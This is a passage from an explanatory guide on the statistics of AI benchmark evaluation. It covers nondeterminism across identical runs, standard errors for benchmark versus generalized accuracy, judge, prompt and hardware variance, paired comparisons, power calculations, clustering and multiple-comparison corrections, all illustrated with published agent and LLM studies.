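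Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature each model's developer recommends, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each set of ten identical runs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not narrow the gap. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0 and from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature of 0.6.

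The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to a number that large, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model computes its token scores from a great many long sums.

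Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences in a model's output for identical requests to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size affects how the graphics chip splits up its sums. It depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so the variation looks random to the user. The paper rejects the common explanation that the parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order. The chip gives identical results when it repeats the same calculation on the same data, and the computations that generate text normally don't depend on which part finishes first.

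These tiny rounding differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, the same model with the same text gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. Every later token then depends on a different text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt and found that processing eight copies together changed the output from the 58th token on, while batches of 32 and 128 copies gave the same output as a single copy. This small test shows that batch size can change an output, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

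Such a difference can make an agent fail a task. In one pair of runs that Bjarnason and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B, running at temperature 0, had to change a component of Django, a Python web framework. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

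Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four small models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For the worst affected model, the standard deviation across the combinations was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics contest, but only 1.04 points on MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three of them. When the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. Another remedy, described by Thinking Machines Lab, is to make the order of the additions independent of the batch size, though this usually slows the model down. Someone testing a model on a company's servers generally can't apply either remedy. Agents also use tools whose results and timing can vary.

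Making a model's answers fully deterministic would not make a single run's score precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly at normal temperature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. A single run's score has the same variance at both temperatures. At normal temperature, two thirds of that variance comes from inconsistent answers and can be averaged away over repeated runs, but at temperature 0 all of it comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it.

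Temperature 0 can also change the ability being measured. DeepSWE-preview, another model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature in a simple scaffold and 20.4% at temperature 0. Evaluators should therefore use the temperature the system will run at in practice and measure the variation between runs.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The size of the error bar depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar items. The best estimate is usually the same for both, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of items would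 have given a different score.

"A is better at fixing software bugs" is at least a claim about generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the right target for narrower questions, such as whether an update has changed how well an agent does on a fixed set of test cases.

Keller and colleagues compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In a basic version, the log-odds that system $j$ answers item $i$ correctly are

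$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - d_i$$

where $\theta_j$ is the system's ability and $d_i$ is the item's difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it treats the systems as fixed and the items as random draws from a population. It estimates how widely difficulty varies in that population, and so how much a score would change with other items.

The researchers tried this with 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, was valid for generalized accuracy but much too large for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of AI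 models could therefore differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

The mixed-effects models also showed where the variation came from. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one made up of word problems about simple tables and the other of judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty.

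The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data and may be too narrow if those assumptions are wrong, although the method offers some ways to check. Estimating difficulty also takes many answers to each item, which an evaluator with 22 models has. An evaluator with only models A and B has far fewer, so simple averages are a sensible place to start.

### Deriving the two standard errors

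Suppose the score is a simple average, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent solves task $i$ in one attempt. Some tasks are easier than others, so $p_i$ varies. Its mean over the population of tasks is the generalized accuracy, and its variance $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-item variance.

A single attempt at task $i$ scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. The variance is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the tasks is the within-item variance, $\sigma_w^2$.

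Now suppose the agent attempts each task $K$ times, and let $\bar{x}_i$ be the share of attempts that succeed. Averaging $K$ independent attempts divides the variance for that task by $K$. The law of total variance adds the variation between tasks to the average variation within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}_i) = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}$$

The benchmark score is the mean of $\bar{x}_i$ over $n$ independently chosen tasks, which divides the variance by $n$:

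$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)$$

For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so their selection adds no uncertainty and the between-item part drops out:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

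These formulas assume that the tasks are independent draws from one population. Coding tasks from the same project often aren't independent, because an agent that struggles with a project's code may fail many of its tasks together. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while one that accounted for the grouping gave 1.34. Treating each passage or project as the unit of sampling corrects for this. If the 400 tasks come from only a dozen projects, even the corrected standard error will be rough.

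The formulas also assume that each task has a fixed success probability and that, given those probabilities, attempts are independent. A server that reuses earlier answers would break the independence assumption, as would an overloaded server that causes fifty tasks to time out in the same run. An evaluator can check for such problems by comparing the overall scores of identical runs. If the scores vary much more than the benchmark formula predicts, something is probably affecting many tasks at once.

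One run cannot separate the variance between items from the variance within items. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of 400 tasks and always fails the rest, so all its variance is between items. A second agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, so all its variance is within items. After one run, each agent has a list of about 240 ones and 160 zeros, and we can't tell from the lists which agent is which. The total variance is about $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ in both cases. The total is enough to compute the generalized standard error, but the benchmark standard error requires at least two runs.

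With $K$ runs, an unbiased estimate of the within-item variance is

$$\hat{\sigma}_w^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\bar{x}_i(1-\bar{x}_i)$$

A task that the agent solves in three of five runs contributes $1.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.30$. The evaluator estimates the between-item variance by subtracting $\hat{\sigma}_w^2/K$ from the variance of the task averages $\bar{x}_i$.

### What repeated runs can and cannot buy

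Suppose these calculations give agent A a between-item variance of 0.16 and a within-item variance of 0.08. The standard errors for its score on 400 tasks, in percentage points, are:

| Runs of each task | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 0.0 |

For one run, the generalized variance is $(0.16 + 0.08)/400 = 0.0006$, so the standard error is 0.024. For five runs, the variance is $(0.16 + 0.016)/400 = 0.00044$, and the standard error is 0.021. More runs cannot reduce this standard error below $\sqrt{0.16/400} = 0.020$ because the benchmark still contains only 400 tasks, but they do keep reducing the benchmark standard error toward zero.

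Five runs of 400 tasks take 2,000 attempts. Spending them on 2,000 different tasks, one attempt each, would reduce the generalized standard error from 2.1 points to 1.1. A common mistake is to treat five runs of the same 400 tasks as 2,000 independent results, which incorrectly gives 1.1 for the five-run data. The correct standard errors are 2.1 points for generalizing to new tasks and 0.6 points for the score on these 400 tasks.

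Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two variances on real programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent exercises from the website LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 15,840 answers. The site's own judge graded every answer. Their summary figures leave out two models whose settings differed from the rest.

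Treating all runs as independent produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for generalized accuracy and about twice as wide as they should be for benchmark accuracy. For GPT-4.1, the interval was 8.6 points wide, but the correct width was 18.2 points for generalized accuracy and 4.1 for benchmark accuracy. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true generalized accuracy 95% of the time did so only 60% to 72% of the time.

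Zhou and colleagues then worked out the most that repetition could achieve. Going from one run to infinitely many divides the generalized variance by

$$1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

For agent A this ratio is 1.5. On the LeetCode problems its median was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. The largest possible reduction for any model was 23%. Repetition would help so little because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

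Those numbers come from single answers at a low temperature of 0.3, so they shouldn't be applied to agents. Results from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that repeated runs can help more when evaluating agents. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% over ten runs at the recommended temperature, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Across 500 tasks, this implies a within-item variance of about 0.10, roughly half the total of 0.18, so unlimited runs would narrow the generalized interval by about 30%. The same calculation gives a within-item share of about a quarter for Devstral-2, a stronger model, in the simple scaffold. These shares are rough because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

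New tasks are not free, however. Someone has to find them, write tests and check that they work. If one new task costs $c_{\text{item}}$ and one attempt costs $c_{\text{run}}$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is to run each task about

$$K^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

times. For agent A, five runs would be best if a new task cost as much as 50 attempts. The exact number matters little, because precision changes slowly around the optimum. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, mainly because even this few can separate the two variances.

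Repeated runs also show how consistent a system is, which an average can hide. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the between-item share of the total variance, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. A value near 1 means the system nearly always succeeds or fails on the same tasks. The intraclass correlation is 0.67 for agent A, and its median in the LeetCode study was 0.74.

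Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that if an agent always fails the same tasks, its users can learn not to give it those tasks, which they can't do with an equally accurate agent that fails unpredictably. Results can vary widely between attempts at the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solves 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

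### Judges, prompts and scaffolds

Adding items or runs reduces the standard error, but the standard error reflects only the factors that the evaluator varied. If every run uses the same judge and prompt, the evaluator can't tell from the data how much a different judge or prompt would change the score.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured these hidden sources with crossed designs, which combine every judge with every grading prompt. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, he used 141 pairs of a prompt and a model's response. Three AI judges decided whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the grading prompt and eight repetitions.

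Differences among the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall score. Differences between their average verdicts contributed 43.8%, disagreements about particular responses contributed 16.7%, and differences in how the prompt's wording affected their verdicts contributed 12.4%. The choice of responses within a hazard category contributed another 20.8%. Repeating the same call contributed less than 0.5%, so an evaluator who only reran the benchmark would have missed almost all the variation.

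On MMLU, by contrast, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key and no judge, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt for only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. Messing also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. If he had counted these as wrong, the prompt's share of the variance would have risen to 70%. He excluded this wording because it changed the answer format and so no longer tested quite the same thing. Evaluators who vary a prompt need a rule for which wordings to exclude, and they should set it before they see the scores.

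To see the effect on an error bar, suppose agent A's score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points from one reasonable prompt to another. If the claim is meant to hold for all such prompts, the variance gains a term:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right) + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the number of prompts and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance between them. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a prompt that helps only on certain tasks. With five runs and one prompt, the standard error is 2.9 points rather than 2.1, and with only one prompt, no number of tasks could bring it below 2. Spreading the runs over four prompts would reduce it to about 2.3.

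For the same reason, a large dataset can make an interval less trustworthy. Messing tested this on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He replaced the voters with AI judges and used the average over three judges and five prompts as the correct result. With 2,000 matches, intervals based on a single judge and prompt contained that result only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. They contained it much more often with 100 matches, because adding data narrowed the intervals around one judge's verdict rather than around the average.

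Adding judges can reduce a score's standard error more cheaply than adding repetitions. On AILuminate, going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. The complete design, with five prompts and eight repetitions, would cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the original. But three judges are too few to estimate a variance well, and the result depends on which models the evaluator picks as judges. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the judges share, so the evaluator still needs to check the judges against human grades.

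When tests do the grading, as with A and B, the scaffold is likely to matter more than the judge. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. After accounting for the overall strength of each model and scaffold, he estimated that the pairing of the two shifts a score with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. An error bar for a model has to include this variation, but one for agent A as a complete product does not.

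### Hardware and time limits

An agent's score can also depend on the machine that runs its code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model, scaffold and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends for the task, while the loosest set no limit.

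Under the strict setting, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. The rate was 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. The score hardly changed up to three times the resources, because most agents whose containers crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources made new solutions possible, and the score rose by almost 4 points. The gap between the strictest and loosest settings was 6 points, more than A's lead over B.

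One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes the container without it. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, so a tight memory limit favours them. A resource limit can therefore change which abilities the benchmark rewards, as well as the average score.

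The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and scores rose by 1.54 points. Its staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but they did not measure this. Slow responses are a particular problem when a benchmark has a time limit, such as 50 minutes per task, because the agent can take fewer steps before time runs out.

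Running the evaluation on several days helps average out changes in server load, but more runs won't cancel out the effect of a memory limit, which pushes every run in the same direction. The evaluator should fix the limit, give both agents the same one and report it. Anthropic recommends stating both the resources each container is guaranteed and the higher level at which the system stops it. The gap between the two should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but not so wide that it raises the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met both conditions.

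### Reporting the score of one system

Many published scores lack the information needed to interpret them. Messing notes that SWE-bench and τ-bench report no intervals, while MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI research skills, base theirs only on differences between repeated runs. Such an interval can be correct for accuracy on the benchmark itself, but it is too narrow for readers who take the score as a measure of general ability. OpenAI warns in its system cards that its method, which resamples only the attempts at each problem, can make intervals too narrow.

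A report on a single system should state five things.

1. **The number of items, $n$.** This means the items that the system actually attempted. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If the items come in groups, such as tasks from the same project, the report should give the number of groups too.
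2. **The number of runs of each item, $K$.** If it differs between items, the report should say so.
3. **What varied between runs and what stayed fixed.** This covers the prompt, judge, scaffold, temperature, hardware and time limits, and the training seed if the claim is about a training method.
4. **Which accuracy the interval is for.** "Benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" are enough, with a description of the wider population in the second case.
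5. **How the evaluator computed the interval.** The formulas above are one option. Another is the bootstrap, in which a program draws $n$ items at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each item together. It recalculates the score, does this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This gives an interval for generalized accuracy.

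If the evaluator ran agent A five times and it still averaged 62%, they could write: "Agent A solved 62% of 400 tasks, averaged over five runs of each. The 95% interval is 57.9% to 66.1% for similar tasks from the same projects and 60.8% to 63.2% for these 400 tasks. We calculated both from the variances between and within tasks, treating tasks as independent. All runs used the same prompt, scaffold, temperature, memory limit and 50-minute deadline, so the intervals do not include the effect of changing any of these."

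## Testing a difference and planning the number of runs

Suppose the evaluator runs both agents five times on the 400 tasks, and the averages are still 62% for A and 58% for B. If B's results vary as much as A's, the 95% intervals for similar tasks are 57.9% to 66.1% for A and 53.9% to 62.1% for B. These data are fairly good evidence that A is better, although many readers would call the result a tie because the intervals overlap by about four points.

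### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Each interval describes one agent, but the claim is about the difference between two agents, which has its own standard error. If the scores came from separate sets of tasks and each had a standard error of $s$, the difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{s^2+s^2} = 1.41s$. A gap would be significant at the 5% level once it exceeded $1.96 \times 1.41s = 2.77s$. The two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds $2 \times 1.96s = 3.92s$, so the overlap rule requires a gap 41% larger than necessary.

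Bars that show one standard error cause the opposite mistake. They separate at a gap of $2s$, which is too small to be significant.

Some published methods still use the overlap rule. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for repeated runs, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. With 95% intervals, this rule rarely declares a false difference but misses many real ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists comparing error bars by eye as common practice and says that it doesn't answer whether there is a difference.

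### The paired difference

A and B attempted the same tasks, which makes the overlap rule even more wasteful. A set of 400 tasks that happens to be easy raises both scores, and most of that shared luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The invented single run might have looked like this:

| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved it** | 192 | 56 |
| **A failed** | 40 | 112 |

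The agents get the same result on 304 tasks, so A's lead of 16 comes entirely from the remaining 96, of which A alone solved 56 and the other agent alone solved 40.

Miller recommends computing the difference on each task, $d_i = \bar{x}_{A,i} - \bar{x}_{B,i}$, and then treating these differences as a single sample. Their mean is the gap between the scores, and their variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_i) = \underbrace{\sigma_{b,A}^2 + \sigma_{b,B}^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}_{\omega^2} + \frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_{w,B}^2}{K_B}$$

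Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the agents' chances of solving a task, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of $p_A - p_B$ across tasks. The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other. Random variation between attempts at the same task doesn't cancel, because the two agents' attempts are independent.

Each agent has a between-item variance of 0.16 and a within-item variance of 0.08. With a covariance of 0.12, $\omega^2$ is $0.16 + 0.16 - 0.24 = 0.08$. Dividing the total variance by 400 and taking the square root gives the standard error.

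| Analysis | Variance per task | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 0.48 | 3.5 | −2.8 to 10.8 |
| Paired, one run | 0.24 | 2.4 | −0.8 to 8.8 |
| Paired, five runs | 0.112 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 7.3 |

Pairing costs nothing and halves the variance of the single-run comparison. Five runs narrow the interval enough to exclude zero.

For a single run scored pass or fail, McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. If the agents were equally good, each of those 96 tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 56 to 40 would occur about 10% of the time (p ≈ 0.10).

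A reader who has only the two averages can't do any of this. Miller suggests publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two systems' item scores. Releasing the item-level results is better still, because anyone can then compare a later system with both agents.

### How many items and runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. At the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The true gap $\delta$ must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, and solving for the number of items gives Miller's formula:

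$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_{w,A}^2/K_A + \sigma_{w,B}^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

| Runs of each task | Tasks needed for a true gap of 4 points | Tasks needed for a true gap of 2 points | Smallest gap detectable with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,180 | 4,710 | 6.9 points |
| 5 | 550 | 2,200 | 4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 390 | 1,570 | 4.0 points |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed. With 400 tasks and five runs per task, the evaluator has about a two in three chance of detecting a true four-point gap. With one run per task, the chance is 37%. Raising the chance to 80% takes 2,360 attempts for both agents together with one run per task and 5,500 with five, but the single-run plan requires building 630 more tasks.

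The power calculation should come before the experiment, using the smallest difference worth detecting and variances from a pilot or from earlier systems. A calculation done afterward with the observed difference only restates the p-value.

Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. With one run of 400 tasks, the observed gap has to exceed 4.8 points to be significant. If the true gap is 4 points, every significant result in A's favour overestimates it.

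Fewer runs are enough if the claim covers only the fixed benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points in their agent experiments. Using that figure, they calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%. The calculation does not cover performance on new tasks.

Testing a claim about a training method requires repeating the training run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between training seeds. With that much variation, comparing two methods would take 16 seeds per method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. Almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, according to the paper.

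Evaluators can work out beforehand whether more repeat runs are worth the money. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether language models could improve their own scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. It compared the first and last scaffolds in 27 independent chains of revisions. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the study could detect an average improvement of about 6.4 to 6.7 points. Evaluating every scaffold ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. If every scaffold's score varies between runs by about 4 points, as one scaffold's did, even unlimited repeats would have lowered the detectable improvement only to about 5.9 points, because most of the variation would be between chains. If the scores vary by 8 points, unlimited repeats would have lowered it to 2.1.

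### Related items

Like the formulas for a single score, these assume independent tasks, so a comparison also needs a correction when many tasks come from the same project. Miller uses clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. For a paired comparison the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_{i} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters, such as projects. It adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. Deviations in the same direction build up, while unrelated ones mostly cancel.

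The size of the correction depends on the benchmark. On RACE-H, where several reading questions share a passage, clustering raised Miller's standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

To plan for clustered items, an evaluator can multiply the variance by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested variance predictions of this kind on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates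 and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

Coding tasks from the same project are much less alike. Across 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a median $\rho$ of 0.034. Even a $\rho$ this small matters when a few projects supply many tasks. Suppose the 400 tasks are split evenly among twelve projects and the differences between A and B have the same $\rho$. The design effect is then 2.1, the five-run standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.4 points, and the interval becomes −0.8 to 8.8. The narrower interval of 0.7 to 7.3 is still appropriate for further tasks from the same twelve projects, but it is too narrow for a claim about other projects.

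Clustered methods are unreliable with few clusters. Qiu drew sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks and calculated intervals by resampling whole projects. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one project they never did, because one project gives no information about how much projects differ.

Qiu suggests estimating $\rho$ from systems that others have already tested. Qiu used ten randomly chosen submissions to predict how much the spread of scores would increase if the tasks came from fewer projects. For a typical new submission, the prediction was within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual submissions varied considerably, so an evaluator should estimate $\rho$ again once the new results are in.

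### Small benchmarks

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators shouldn't rely on it with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if an agent solves 20 of 20 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

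Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Confidence intervals based on the normal approximation were too narrow, especially on the smallest sets. Even with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

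For a single score they recommend either of two simple replacements. One is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. The other is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and, after $S$ successes in $n$ attempts, takes the middle 95% of a $\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+n-S)$ distribution. For 20 out of 20, both have a lower limit of about 84%.

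Comparisons can fail in the same way. Suppose two models attempt 30 problems, and the first solves four that the second misses, while the second solves none that the first misses. The normal paired interval for the 13-point gap is 1 to 25 points, which looks significant because it excludes zero. But if the models were equally good, four problems on which they differ would all favour the same model one time in eight. Bonett and Price's interval corrects for the small sample by adding one imaginary problem in each model's favour before computing the gap. It runs from −2 to 27 points, which includes zero.

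Bowyer and colleagues also prefer a Bayesian method for paired comparisons that models the correlation between the two systems' answers. Their simulations give it some advantage because they drew the true accuracies from the distribution the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. Arawjo later ran a broader comparison, with awkward artificial data and samples of real benchmark results. On pass-or-fail comparisons, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than Bowyer and colleagues' paired method. For such comparisons on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends Bonett–Price intervals with a version of McNemar's test, and strongly advises against the bootstrap.

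None of this changes the result for A and B. On the single run of 400 tasks, the normal and Bonett–Price intervals are both −0.8 to 8.8.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Evaluation data often have several levels, with repeated attempts at tasks, tasks within projects, and projects within a field. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that models all the levels together. A simple version for one agent's success rate $p_j$ in project $j$ is

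$$\operatorname{logit}(p_j) = \alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau)$$

On this log-odds scale, the model estimates the average $\mu$ and the spread $\tau$ along with each project's value. The estimate for a project with only five tasks is pulled strongly towards the average, while the estimate for a project with 200 tasks stays close to that project's own result. This is called partial pooling, and it makes sparse data more useful. If the model includes terms for both agents and for the difficulty of each task, it also makes a paired comparison.

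The gain in precision depends on assuming that the projects are similar enough to treat as draws from one distribution, and that this distribution has roughly the right shape. The analyst also has to choose priors, which specify what values are plausible before seeing the data. Two or three projects provide little information about $\tau$, so the prior largely determines the strength of the pooling. Luettgau and colleagues respond that their priors are at least open to criticism, and recommend simulating data from them to check whether the results look sensible.

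The software approximates the answer by random sampling, so the analyst must also check that several independent sampling chains agree. According to its documentation, *HiBayES* is for people who already understand their data and the candidate models.

Some of the framework's decision rules are weaker than its statistical models. Luettgau and colleagues declare a difference only when two intervals don't overlap, and call two models equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. By the second rule, a model that solves 12 of 20 tasks is equivalent to one that solves 1,500 of 2,000, because the first model's interval, about 39% to 78%, contains the second's. The scores are 15 points apart, but 20 tasks are too few to show whether the models differ. A better test would use the probability distribution of the difference, which the fitted statistical model already provides.

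### Many models and many benchmarks

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real difference. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A leaderboard of 37 models involves 666 pairwise comparisons.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$ for $m$ comparisons, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods are stricter than necessary when all the comparisons use the same items, because the results are then correlated. For such data, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method if there are at least 30 items, because it takes the correlations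 into account.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the amount of data needed to detect a given difference. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents. With 100 observations, it could detect a paired difference of 0.28 standard deviations in a single test, but only 0.48 after correcting for all 666 pairs. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take almost three times as much data. Naming one main comparison before the results are in, as part of pre-registration, requires much less data.

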